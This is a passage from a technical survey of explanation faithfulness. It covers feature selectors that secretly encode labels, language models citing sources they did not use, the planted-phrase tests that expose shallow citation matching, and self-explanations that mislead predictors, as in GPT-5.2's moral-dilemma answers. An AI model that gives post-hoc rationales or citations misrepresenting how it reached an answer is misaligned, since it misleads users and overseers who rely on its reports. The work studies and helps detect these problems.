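Random training also doesn't prevent cherry-picking. A selector can still predict the label from the whole text and then choose the words that most strongly suggest it. Puli and colleagues describe a review in which the writer's day was terrible and the film was "not great". A selector could correctly predict from "not great" that the review is negative and then show "terrible", which is a stronger sign of a negative review but describes the writer's day.

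Oosterhuis and colleagues show that such effects matter for REAL-X too. They built a small task with ten yes-or-no features and calculated the best accuracy any selector could achieve without leakage for a given number of features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and a fourth method, TabNet, all exceeded this limit, which is possible only if the selections carry extra information. Puli and colleagues likewise found that when REAL-X could select only one of the four patches, it always chose the relevant animal picture and hid the colour.

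### Filling the gaps with random values

L2X and INVASE replace every hidden feature with a fixed value such as zero, so the predictor can easily recognise which features are missing. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) replaces them with random draws from real data, so a value of 3 might be the true value or a random replacement. The selector and predictor can then train together without an obvious way to pass on the answer through the choice of features.

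Their selector gives each feature a number m between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives

z = m · x + (1 − m) · random draw

The predictor receives the unchanged feature when m = 1 and only the random draw when m = 0. Since m can take any value in between, ordinary gradients can train the whole system. The penalty on the amount selected starts near zero and gradually increases during training, so that the predictor can become accurate before the selector has to select less.

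Ellinson and colleagues used the same kind of artificial data as Jethani and colleagues. The table covers the three tasks in which one number determines which others matter:

| Method | Deciding number selected | Relevant features found | Share of selected features that were irrelevant | Typical run time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hide&Seek | 100% | 97–99% | 3–4% | 5 seconds |
| REAL-X | 100% | 88–98% | 4–15% | 76 seconds |
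| INVASE | about 51% | 83–90% | 1–9% | 79 minutes |
| L2X | about 58% | 44–53% | 47–65% | 3 seconds |

The result for INVASE fits a prediction that Ellinson and colleagues derive. A joint system can show the deciding number only when it is positive, so that a blank means the number is negative. The system then selects one fewer feature in half of all cases without losing accuracy. When the researchers corrected only this omission, the share of relevant features that INVASE found rose to almost 100%.

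Hide&Seek had mixed results on credit-card data with strongly correlated features and artificial labels. It did best on the three tasks with a deciding feature, but on one of the tasks without a deciding feature, its F1 was 67, while INVASE's was 100.

Ellinson and colleagues argue that a selector can't encode the answer in its choice of features if every feature is either kept or replaced completely and the replacements fit the features that remain. Their system meets neither condition, because it mixes values and draws each replacement independently. Even if both conditions were met, the argument seems to require that the selection not depend on the hidden values. Suppose a feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the selector keeps every 1 and hides every 0. Half of the replacements will be 1, so the predictor receives 1 in 75% of cases instead of 50%. Whenever it receives a 0, it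 can infer that the feature was hidden.

The method would be harder to apply to text. If a program replaced the hidden sentences of the ibuprofen abstract with sentences from random papers, a pretrained encoder would probably detect that a sentence about bridge construction didn't belong. A language model could write more fitting replacements, but these might contain a false finding, which the verifier couldn't distinguish from the real one.

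### Adding an opponent

Yu and colleagues add a second predictor, which tries to predict the label from the text that the selector left out. The selector has to help the first predictor and make the task hard for the second. Its loss includes the term

max(L_selected − L_rest + h, 0)

where L_selected and L_rest are the losses of the two predictors and h is the gap that the selector should achieve. Suppose h is 0.5 and the selector signals REFUTES by picking only the ACE2 sentence. The first predictor has a loss of 0.05. The second can still read both findings and gives REFUTES a probability of 0.90, so its loss is 0.11. The penalty is 0.05 − 0.11 + 0.5 = 0.44. If the selector picks both findings instead, the first predictor's loss is 0.11, while the second has to guess between two labels and has a loss of 0.69. The penalty is then zero.

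Yu and colleagues prove that a selection that is sufficient, comprehensive and compact is an optimal solution under their objective. This makes the evidence longer, because the selector must also include repetitions of the same finding. The second predictor, which sees only the unselected features, may also miss a deciding feature that the selector left out. If the selector takes the X-ray but not the troponin value, the second predictor may be unable to use the value without the image. Puli and colleagues prove that remove and retrain, which also tests for information in the unselected features, gives its best score to selections of this kind.

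Another kind of opponent selects evidence to mislead the predictor. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses three components with names from a protocol in complexity theory. Merlin selects features that should lead to the right label. Morgana selects features from the same input that should lead to a wrong one. Arthur, the classifier, isn't told which of them made the selection and may answer "don't know".

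This discourages simple codes. If Arthur learns that being shown sentence 2 means REFUTES, Morgana can show him sentence 2 of an abstract that supports its claim, and he will give the wrong label. Arthur therefore learns to answer "don't know" when a sentence's content doesn't determine the label, and Merlin has to find a sentence that does.

Two measurable error rates then give a guarantee. Let ε_c be the rate at which Arthur fails to give the right label with Merlin's features, and ε_s the rate at which Morgana gets a wrong label from Arthur, each for the worse of two classes. Precision here means how often other inputs that contain the selected feature belong to the same class. If the classes are equally common, the average precision of Merlin's features is at least

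1 − ε_c − k·ε_s / (1 − ε_c + k·ε_s)

The factor k depends on how much better Merlin is than Morgana at finding features, and on whether features spread over many inputs in one class are concentrated in a few inputs in the other. With both error rates at 5%, precision is at least 0.90 when k = 1, but only at least about 0.61 when k = 10. Wäldchen and colleagues can't yet measure k for a complex dataset and have to assume it is small.

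They tested the method on census data by training a system to accept only men while penalising Merlin for showing the "sex" feature. Without Morgana, Merlin signalled a person's sex by selecting education for men and working hours for women. With Morgana, Merlin showed "sex" despite the penalty, unless the penalty was high enough to make Merlin hide it, in which case accuracy fell to 45%, roughly chance. On pairs of handwritten digits, the guaranteed precision was always below the measured precision, as it should be, but it was far too low to be useful for small selections. The theory covers only two classes and assumes that every input has one correct label.

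### Choosing without looking ahead

Oosterhuis and colleagues remove the selector's access to the full text. Their method, SUWR, starts with everything hidden and reveals features in steps. Each choice can depend only on features already visible, and the selector can't undo a choice. Its choices therefore can't carry information about text that is still hidden.

For an abstract, such a selector might always start with the last sentence and then decide whether to pick another. Its first choice can depend on the claim, if the claim is visible from the start, but not on the abstract's text, so the first sentence it gives the reader may be useless. The selector must also run again at every step.

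The restriction didn't make predictions worse in the tests. On the three artificial tasks with a deciding feature, SUWR ranked positive above negative examples more reliably than the four other methods, scoring 0.81 to 0.90, where 0.5 is chance. REAL-X scored 0.75 to 0.84. Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest that systems with leakage overfit because they have many more ways to memorise the training data. SUWR always selected the deciding feature, but on one of these tasks up to about 20% of the features it selected were irrelevant.

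### Post-hoc explanations can leak the label too

SHAP and LIME usually score words by how much they raise the probability of one label. A program that shows only the highest-scoring words therefore hides the evidence for other labels. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) gives the example of a hospital note stating that a patient denies chest pain. A model that reads the whole note might predict a 55% chance of readmission. If the explanation for "readmission" leaves out "denies", only "chest pain" remains, and the risk may look like 80%.

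The problem is worst when a developer computes each explanation for the correct label, for example while analysing a test set. The label then determines which words the explanation shows, so the words reveal the label. Jethani and colleagues prove that the selected words can predict the label better than the entire text does. With an ideal predictor, this can happen only if the selection has added information about the answer.

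If the program instead explains the model's predicted label, it uses no information beyond the text. On average, the explanations then can't predict the correct label better than the full text does, but an individual explanation can still make the predicted label look too certain. A fact-checker needs to know when a verdict of REFUTES has a probability of only 55% and the abstract also contains evidence for the claim.

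Their repair, SHAP-KL, values a selection by how closely it reproduces the probabilities of all labels:

value(S) = −Σ_y p(y | x) · log [ p(y | x) / p(y | S) ]

In the readmission example, SHAP-KL assigns a value of −0.16 to a selection that leads to a probability of 80% and −0.005 to one that leads to 60%. It ranks the 60% selection higher because 60% is closer to the model's 55%. Ordinary SHAP for "readmission" would rank the 80% selection higher because it gives that label a higher probability.

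Jethani and colleagues tested ten explainers on heart recordings, images of the retina and hospital discharge summaries. When they computed explanations for the correct label, many of the usual methods selected evidence that predicted the label better than the full input did on all three datasets. Errors in the evaluator could explain part of the excess, but SHAP-KL and a faster variant exceeded the full input much less, so leakage is the more likely cause. When they used the predicted label instead, SHAP-KL's advantage depended on the dataset. It scored better than its ordinary counterpart on the heart recordings (−0.073 against −0.095, where higher is better), but about the same as LIME on the discharge summaries (−0.618 against −0.614, well within the margin of error).

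### How strong is the evidence for text?

The clearest demonstrations of encoding use pixels and artificial numbers. For text, Yu and colleagues show beer reviews in which the selections of two joint methods degenerated. In a review that called a beer "really cloudy" and "pretty gross", a selector that had first predicted the label picked a full stop, "looks", and "no" twice. With an opponent added, the system picked "pretty gross" and "no lacing". Yu and colleagues warn that predicting the label first can make codes more likely, because the selector then has the label to encode. The example fits this, though "no" is also weak evidence of a negative review. The BERT selectors of Yuan and colleagues sometimes chose mostly punctuation and function words, which also hints at encoding.

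Puli and colleagues found encoding in a language model that had no joint training. They gave Llama 3 short invented reviews with one adjective for the writer's day and one for the film. A final sentence either left the adjectives as they were or told the reader to swap them. The model had to predict the sentiment and list all the words on which it had based its selection. In more than 70% of the reviews, it listed the adjective that described the film but not the final sentence, which determined which adjective that was. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78, below −0.69, the lowest score that a selection without encoding can have in this test.

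A person might well have marked the same adjective, since human annotators leave out context too. The gold sentence for the ibuprofen claim doesn't mention COVID-19, but an annotator marked it, which suggests that the abstract is about COVID-19. Under Puli and colleagues' definition, this gold evidence encodes part of the answer. Wadden and colleagues' pipeline seems to have learned to use such information.

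That is the closest any of this work comes to encoding by sentence selection in claim verification, and it is mild because the sentences were still relevant. None of these studies has shown a claim verifier relying on sentence positions as in the opening example. The risk is probably greatest for selectors trained only on labels. Gold evidence trains a selector to choose relevant sentences, and FRESH never trains its selector on the final classifier's success, although that classifier could still learn an accidental link between the selection and the label.

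A developer can check for the simplest codes by training a small classifier to predict the label from only the positions of the selected sentences. If it does much better than always guessing the most common label, the positions carry information about the label. This can happen without a code, for example if abstracts that refute a claim tend to state their findings later, so the next step would be to run an evaluator trained on random sentences. Neither check would reliably detect a selector that picks real but one-sided evidence.

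## Should a language model cite its evidence while answering or afterwards?

A classifier can compute a label and evidence scores at the same time, but a language model writes one token after another, so either the answer or the evidence has to come first. Suppose a model has a few abstracts and has to answer whether ibuprofen worsens COVID-19. It can produce evidence in three ways:

- It writes the answer and the citations in one pass, for example "Ibuprofen does not appear to make COVID-19 more severe [2]."
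- It writes the answer without citations, and a separate step then finds a source for each sentence.
- It first picks or quotes passages and then writes the answer from them.

Citing in one pass goes by the name of *generation-time citation*, and adding sources to a finished answer is *post-hoc citation*.

### What the order allows

If a model writes the label REFUTES and then quotes a sentence as evidence, quoting the sentence can't have influenced the label. The sentence itself may have, because it was already in the prompt. If the model answered without any documents and a search engine found the source later, the source can't have influenced the label either.

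Citing while answering usually has the same limit on a smaller scale. A marker such as [2] comes at the end of a sentence, so the model picks the source after writing the statement, and the marker can affect only the text that follows. *ReClaim*, the method in *Ground Every Sentence*, instead alternates between references and sentences of the answer.

Evidence written before the answer can influence it, but doesn't have to. The model's internal vectors may already contain the answer before the model writes the first word of evidence, and the model may then quote text that supports that answer. It can also ignore the quotation and answer from the rest of the prompt or from what it learned in training. The answer is guaranteed to depend on the evidence only if a second model produces the answer and receives nothing but the evidence, as in a select-then-predict pipeline.

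In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) ran an early test of whether a model should explain a label before or after predicting it. They collected the human explanations for sentence pairs that Wiegreffe, Hase and their colleagues later used, and trained recurrent networks, which were common before BERT. One model predicted the label and then wrote an explanation. In the reverse design, one network wrote an explanation from the two sentences, and a second predicted the label from the explanation alone.

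| Order | Label accuracy | Correct explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label only | 84.01% | – |
| Label, then explanation | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explanation, then label | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Explanation (written with attention), then label | 81.71% | 64.27% |

Explaining first lowered accuracy by a little over two points but gave much better explanations. The order was only one of the causes. Attention, which lets the network draw on individual words of the input, accounts for about half of the largest gain in explanation quality. Camburu and colleagues also chose the label-first model's settings by its label accuracy, but the explanation-first models' settings by how well they predicted human explanations. They judged the explanations' correctness by hand on only 100 test examples.

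They conclude that a correct label from an explanation-first model is more likely to be right for the right reasons. But these models were right about the label more often than about the explanation, so some correct labels must have come from faulty explanations. The label network was 96.83% accurate on human explanations, partly because people tend to word explanations of contradictions differently from others. A faulty explanation could therefore still encode the right label in its wording.

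### Eight methods on four datasets

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared four methods that cite while answering with four that cite afterwards, using FEVER and three other datasets. ALCE has questions with short passages, LongBench-Cite has questions with long documents, and REASONS has sentences from scientific papers that need a reference.

Each dataset suits one approach better, so the researchers adapted them. For ALCE and LongBench-Cite, they first produced answers without citations, and the post-hoc methods then added sources. For FEVER, the generation-time methods wrote out the claim with a citation, while the post-hoc methods attached one to the existing claim. The FEVER test therefore measures how well a method finds a source for a claim, not how the timing of citation affects a SUPPORTS or REFUTES verdict.

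The simplest method of each kind used only a prompt. Another added retrieval, searching for passages and ranking them before the model cites them. The advanced generation-time method, CoT Citation, retrieves evidence and reasons step by step before answering. Its post-hoc counterpart, CEG, retrieves sources for an answer, then attaches and checks citations over several rounds. All of these ran on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The comparison also included one fine-tuned model of each kind, but the two did not run on any of the same datasets.

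*Citation correctness* is the F1 of the citations against the gold ones. *Coverage* is the proportion of gold citations that appear in the response. All figures are percentages:

| Dataset | Method | Correctness, while answering | Correctness, afterwards | Coverage, while answering | Coverage, afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALCE | Prompt only | 13.0 | 88.1 | 27.4 | 78.4 |
| ALCE | Retrieval | 31.9 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 62.0 |
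| ALCE | Advanced | 20.5 | 42.2 | 37.2 | 74.8 |
| LongBench-Cite | Prompt only | 9.9 | 4.0 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| LongBench-Cite | Retrieval | 16.7 | 9.3 | 57.7 | 78.0 |
| LongBench-Cite | Advanced | 12.1 | 11.5 | 65.2 | 78.2 |
| REASONS | Prompt only | 1.7 | 2.9 | 95.4 | 94.6 |
| REASONS | Retrieval | 28.2 | 27.2 | 80.2 | 81.4 |
| REASONS | Advanced | 27.2 | 25.9 | 97.0 | 98.9 |
| FEVER | Prompt only | 27.2 | 21.2 | 50.2 | 75.2 |
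| FEVER | Retrieval | 76.9 | 67.1 | 70.2 | 75.4 |
| FEVER | Advanced | 93.7 | 76.6 | 27.2 | 74.4 |

The retrieval rows come closest to a fair comparison of timing, because the advanced methods differ in many other ways. With retrieval, post-hoc citation had higher coverage on all four datasets, by 1 to 28 points, but generation-time citation was more correct on three of them.

Retrieval usually mattered more than timing. On FEVER, it raised correctness by 50 points for generation-time citation and by 46 for post-hoc citation. Saxena and colleagues describe such gains as consistent across datasets, but on ALCE, adding retrieval to post-hoc citation lowered correctness from 88.1 to 34.0. Post-hoc citation without retrieval had a precision of exactly 100% on ALCE, which may reflect a quirk in the set-up.

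The coverage figures also need caution. As defined, coverage should be nearly the same as recall, yet CoT Citation on FEVER had 88.1% recall and 27.2% coverage. On REASONS, prompting alone reached about 95% coverage but less than 3% correctness.

Two annotators also checked 100 responses for each method and dataset. They found that every claim was adequately supported in 78% of the post-hoc responses and 69% of the generation-time ones. Some citations were invented or pointed outside the reference collection, and these appeared in 37% of the post-hoc responses and 41% of the generation-time ones.

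Saxena and colleagues recommend retrieval with post-hoc citation as the default in high-stakes fields such as healthcare and law, and generation-time citation where precision matters most, as in strict claim verification. The post-hoc default is sensible if a missing source does more harm than a wrong one. But a doctor with two minutes to check an answer might prefer fewer citations that are more often right.

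The best order also varied by dataset in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026), which scored how well models found the exact supporting passage. When Qwen3, with 8 billion parameters, was asked to quote its evidence after each claim, its quotations reached an F1 of only 12.8 on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. Constrained decoding, which lets the model write only text that occurs in the document, raised this to 55.1, and replacing slightly wrong quotations with the closest real passage raised it to 61.9. A baseline that answered first and then searched the documents scored 75.1. But on biomedical questions, the corrected quotations scored 24.2 and the search baseline 16.8.

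### Training a model to cite

*C²-Cite*, from Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *C2-Cite*, trains a language model to cite as it writes. An ordinary model treats "[2]" as a few characters with no fixed connection to document 2. C²-Cite turns each marker into a single token and gives it the average of the vectors of the document's tokens. At every position, a small classifier predicts whether a word or a citation comes next. For a citation, the model computes

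p = softmax(C · z)

where z is a transformed version of its current vector and C contains one vector per document. The result is a probability for each document. Training minimises

L = L_word + 0.2 · L_citation + 0.1 · L_router + 0.1 · L_attention

L_word is the usual loss for predicting the next word, L_citation penalises citing the wrong document, and L_router penalises citing in the wrong place. L_attention makes the model use earlier citations when predicting later words. The design resembles the joint models built on BERT.

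Yu and colleagues tested it with Llama 3 8B on three ALCE datasets. Here a separate model judged whether the cited documents supported each sentence:

| Method | Citation F1 | Answer correctness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt to cite while answering | 35.3 | 22.1 |
| Answer, then retrieve sources and revise | 29.6 | 15.3 |
| Select evidence, then answer | 23.6 | 10.9 |
| Front, fine-tuned to cite while answering | 50.3 | 20.7 |
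| Ordinary fine-tuning on C²-Cite's data | 32.8 | 22.1 |
| C²-Cite, best version | 53.2 | 24.3 |

The paper's headline gains of 5.8% in citation F1 and 17.4% in answer correctness are relative improvements over Front, which also cites while answering. In absolute terms, they are 2.9 and 3.6 points. C²-Cite led the answer-first baseline by 24 points in citation F1, but that baseline had no fine-tuning, so we can't attribute the lead to timing. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, which is a better baseline, the new citation mechanism seems to have added about 20 points.

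The answer-first baseline appears to be CEG, the advanced post-hoc method of Saxena and colleagues. CEG clearly beat generation-time citation with retrieval in their test on ALCE, but here it did worse than a simple prompt. The two studies used different measures and implementations, and these differences evidently affect the ranking as much as timing does.

Yu and colleagues also found that ordinary fine-tuning on answers with citations made the model's answers less correct than fine-tuning on answers without citations. They suspect that the citation markers disrupt the writing patterns the model learned earlier. C²-Cite largely avoided this loss.

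*Think Before You Attribute* (Batista, Vatai and Wahib, 2025) presents SAFE, a system that adds citations without changing the language model. SAFE trains a small classifier to predict whether a sentence needs no source, one source or several, using 24 features such as the sentence's length and the number of names in it. A matching step then picks the quotations whose vectors are closest to the sentence's vector. SAFE can run while the model is still writing its answer, but it can only process a sentence once it is complete, so in that respect it is a quick form of post-hoc citation.

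On a dataset that Batista and colleagues had cleaned by hand, the classifier predicted the number of sources correctly for 95.7% of sentences, compared with 84% for always predicting one source. On the two original datasets, it did about as well as always predicting one. Adding the classifier to a method that always picks the closest quotation raised the share of correctly sourced sentences from 70.9% to 74.9% on the cleaned data, and by less than two percentage points on the originals. Both versions match sources after the answer is written, so the gains show the value of knowing how many sources to look for, not of citing earlier.

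SAFE also can't reject a sentence that the document doesn't support. When ChatGPT made up part of a summary, SAFE attached seemingly random quotations to the invented sentences.

### Correct and faithful citations

All of these scores measure whether the source is the right one or supports the statement. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call such a citation *correct*. For it to be *faithful*, the source must also have had a causal influence on the statement. A model that knows from training that Berlin is the capital of Germany may write this down, look for a document that agrees and cite it. The citation is correct but not faithful, and the reader sees the same text as if the model had used the document. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalization*. (Yeginbergen and colleagues use "faithfulness" for whether a citation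 supports its claim, which is correctness in this sense.)

Wallat and colleagues describe post-hoc citations as unfaithful by design. If the model had the passages in its prompt, the later search may happen to return one it used, but nothing in the method makes this likely. Generation-time citations can be faithful, but they are not guaranteed to be.

A correct citation is enough for a reader who only wants to check one statement. Faithfulness, meaning that the model based its answer on the source it cites, matters once the source changes. If a hospital revises its dosing guideline, a model that answers from memory may repeat the old dose while citing the new guideline.

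### How often do models cite sources they did not use?

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, created this situation deliberately. They took questions whose answers contained a number, usually a date, that also appeared in the retrieved passages. They replaced that number throughout the passages with a false one and asked again. A model that gave the false number had used the passages, and one that repeated the original had answered from memory.

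| Model | Claims from memory | Of these, with a citation | Claims from passages, with a citation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

Four of the six models cited a source about as often when they answered from memory as when they used the passages, so their citations gave the reader almost no information about where a claim came from. The two smallest models often left out citations altogether. All six are small and old by now. The citation rate rose with size among the Qwen models, but the researchers didn't test larger ones.

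The two largest Qwen models answered from memory more often when the false date was further from the true one. They did so in 4.6% and 8.5% of cases when the date was 2 to 5 years off, and in 16.3% and 17.6% when it was 120 to 200 years off. An implausible date may itself have made the models less likely to rely on the passage, so the smaller edits are probably closer to normal use.

The rates may also be too low, because the test detects reliance on memory only when the model follows its memory over a contradicting passage. In normal use the passage and the model's memory mostly agree, and a model that would follow the passage in a conflict may still rely on memory when the two agree. Qwen2.5 7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of the claims, and it followed the edited passage in 191 of these.

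The 14B model gave a more useful answer in about a quarter of cases, reporting both the passage's number and the one it had memorized, with a warning that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these cases as use of the passage.

They then tested whether a standard support checker, a model that judges whether a passage entails a claim, could identify the claims that the models had made from memory. It did no better than chance for any of the six models. They argue that this is unavoidable because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That holds for ordinary text, but in this experiment the edited passages contradicted the remembered numbers. The failure here shows that the checker did not detect a changed number, which a good checker should have done.

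Comparing the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages worked better. The method's AUROC, the chance that a random claim from memory scores higher than a random claim from the passages, averaged 0.79; guessing would score 0.5. But at most 45% of the claims it flagged as coming from memory really did. The method mostly detects whether the model could have produced the number without the passages, which doesn't show whether the model used them.

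### How a model picks the source

Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model picks its sources by matching words. They took a short phrase from an answer by Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built for answering with citations, appended it to another document, and asked the question again. Among the new answers that repeated the phrase, 12% cited the altered document if it was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the first answer had cited it for something else.

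Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5 7B and added a control without the planted words. The control matters most for documents that the answer already cited. Without the planted words, the model cited 100% of these by definition, so the 79 to 90% it cited after the planting is not evidence that the words attracted citations. The planted words led the model to cite relevant documents that the answer had not cited in 14.0% and 14.8% of cases on two datasets of Wikipedia questions, 9.1% on a third and 2.9% on web texts.

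In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article on Ledger was still available.

This is good evidence of shallow matching, but the 14% does not measure how many citations are unfaithful. The model may well have used the article the first time, and a citation that stays in place despite the planted words may still be attached to an answer from memory. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more charitable interpretation, since the planted words are in the document and the prompt told the model to answer from the documents.

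van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the matching inside Llama 3.1 8B. They asked questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a relevant or an irrelevant document, copied internal vectors from one run into the other, and measured how the model's preference for starting a citation changed. The vector for "Uganda" in the question had a strong effect, although the question was identical in both runs. It seems to record whether the name also occurs in the document. The vector at the answer itself was not among the most decisive. Amplifying the parts involved in citing by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers.

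They conclude that the model can decide what to cite in parallel with producing the answer. The irrelevant documents were about other subjects, though, so matching names was enough to solve this task. The model might use a more careful method when several documents mention the same name, such as Uganda.

Rewarding correct answers doesn't fix the problem. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that had already been trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. None followed the planted words clearly less often than the original model, and one followed them slightly more often on the web texts. The test would probably have detected an improvement of seven points. However, the agents had to work from five fixed passages instead of making the searches they were trained to make.

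Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding the planting test to training and penalising a model whose citation follows the planted words, but they have not tried this. A model could learn to ignore stray phrases at the end of a passage and still cite sources it did not use, just as a verifier can learn to score well on comprehensiveness by recognising missing text. *ProvenAI* (2026) measures influence more directly, by removing a source and checking whether the answer or its citations change. It separately scores whether the citations match the gold sources.

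## Does a language model explain itself better than an outside explainer?

A citation identifies a source but doesn't show how the source led to the answer. A language model can explain this in its own words, for example by writing that it chose REFUTES because patients who took ibuprofen did no worse. Such a *self-explanation* resembles a joint model's output because one network produces both the verdict and the explanation. The alternative is an outside explainer, such as another language model, a deletion method like SHAP, or a program that reads the first model's internal vectors.

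The model that reached a verdict has information about it that an outside explainer may lack. But, as with a shared encoder, the explanation may not use that information. The model can instead look through the text for good reasons, as it would when explaining anyone else's verdict.

### Predicting the model's next answer

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation of its own answer helps an observer predict how the model will answer a similar question. For example, a model receives a description of a man in his forties with chest pain, normal cholesterol and normal blood pressure. It says whether he has heart disease and explains its answer. The researchers then pick another patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two features. A second language model, the predictor, receives the first question, the first model's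 answer and the new question. It predicts the first model's new answer, once without the explanation and once with it.

The LAS measure of Hase and colleagues had to correct for explanations that give the answer away. Here the predictor always has the original answer and must predict a different one, so an explanation that only repeats the answer adds nothing. The measure is

gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without

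normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 6 percentage points. The largest possible gain was 20 points, so the normalised gain is 30%.

The 18 models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The 7,000 pairs of questions came from seven datasets on topics such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points when averaged over five predictors, or 11 to 37% of the possible improvement.

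To compare these with outside explanations, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. They used the top three models of each family. The table gives the normalised gain:

| Model being predicted | With its own explanations | With explanations from other families |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
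| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations did better than the substitutes for all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, and the researchers conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the substitutes produced about nine-tenths of the improvement. Most of the benefit of a self-explanation therefore seems to come from a sensible argument for the answer, which any capable model that gave the same answer can supply. The outside models had neither observed the model they were explaining on further questions nor read its internal vectors, so the comparison doesn't show how a better-informed explainer would do.

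Explanations can help predictors on average even when some are seriously misleading. In 6 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to let the car drive on, explaining that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

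Across all models, the normalised gain was 6% on the moral dilemmas and 43% on diabetes. For predictions of income, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when sex or race did. Mayne and colleagues think most failures in their data came from difficulty describing complicated reasoning, not from hiding a social bias. Some failures are unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer twice. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always picked the model's most likely answer would have reached 78%, so randomness accounts for only part of the gap between the model's 36% and a perfect score.

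The test also depends on which similar questions the researchers choose. The shortcut verifier, for example, outputs REFUTES whenever a claim contains "worsens". Its explanation might be that the patients on ibuprofen did no worse. If the new abstract reports that they did do worse, the explanation will lead the predictor to expect SUPPORTS, but the verifier will still output REFUTES, so the test will expose the problem. If the new abstract differs only in the number of patients, the predictor will correctly expect REFUTES, and the false explanation won't lower the score. The main results are limited to yes-or-no questions about people or situations with a short list of features, which are much simpler than a scientific abstract.

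### Training a copy and a stranger on the same task

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained two explainers of Qwen3-8B in the same way: a copy of Qwen3-8B and an outside model. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" at the end. Each explainer had to state whether the answer would change without the hint, and what the new answer would be. The researchers found the correct response by removing the hint and running Qwen again, so training rewarded explanations that matched Qwen's behaviour rather than ones that people find convincing.

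| Explainer | Predicting whether the answer changes (macro F1) | Whole response correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy of Qwen3-8B, trained | 87.0 | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 70.5 | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 44.4 | 8.9% |

The trained copy did much better than Llama, but Qwen without this training did worst. It predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the answer changed in about half, so asking an ordinary model whether a hint influenced it would have been nearly useless here.

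The copy may do better by working out what it would answer without the hint and comparing that answer with the hint, rather than by inspecting its own reasoning. The same procedure would mislead Llama, because Llama would often answer the question differently. Which procedure the copy uses makes little difference to a user who wants to know whether the hint mattered.

Li, Guo and colleagues kept the original Qwen frozen and trained only the copy. In classifier terms, the copy is a post-hoc explainer that starts from the verifier's weights, and it keeps most of the advantage a model has when explaining itself.

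### Deleting the passages a model quotes

Most users ask a language model for reasons without training it to give them. *SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) tested such reasons with two recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6-Terra. The models read clinical trial protocols, predicted whether each trial would be completed and how many people it would enrol, and quoted up to five passages in support.

The comparison was a *concept probe*, a simple predictor built on the internal vectors of Llama 3.1 8B. A *sparse autoencoder*, a second network, rewrites each vector as a combination of a few active features out of 65,536. A language model gives the features names, such as "histological or cytological confirmation of cancer". The probe records which named features occur anywhere in the protocol and computes

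log-odds of the outcome = b + Σ w_j z_j

where z_j is 1 if feature j is present and 0 if not. The probe's explanation lists the features with the largest contributions and quotes the passage where each is most active. No approximation is needed, because these contributions are the terms the probe adds up. They don't explain why Llama's vectors contain a particular feature.

Shen deleted the quoted passages from 250 protocols per task and compared the change in the prediction with the change from deleting random passages of the same number and length. For trial completion, deleting the probe's passages had 2.6 times the effect of deleting random ones. The ratio was 1.4 for DeepSeek and 1.2 for GPT-5.6. In 37% of protocols, DeepSeek gave exactly the same probability after all the passages it had quoted were deleted. For the number of participants, the ratios were between 1.8 and 1.9 for all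 three, so the probe had no advantage.

Between 16 and 19% of the language models' quotations could not be found in the protocols, while the probe copies its passages directly.

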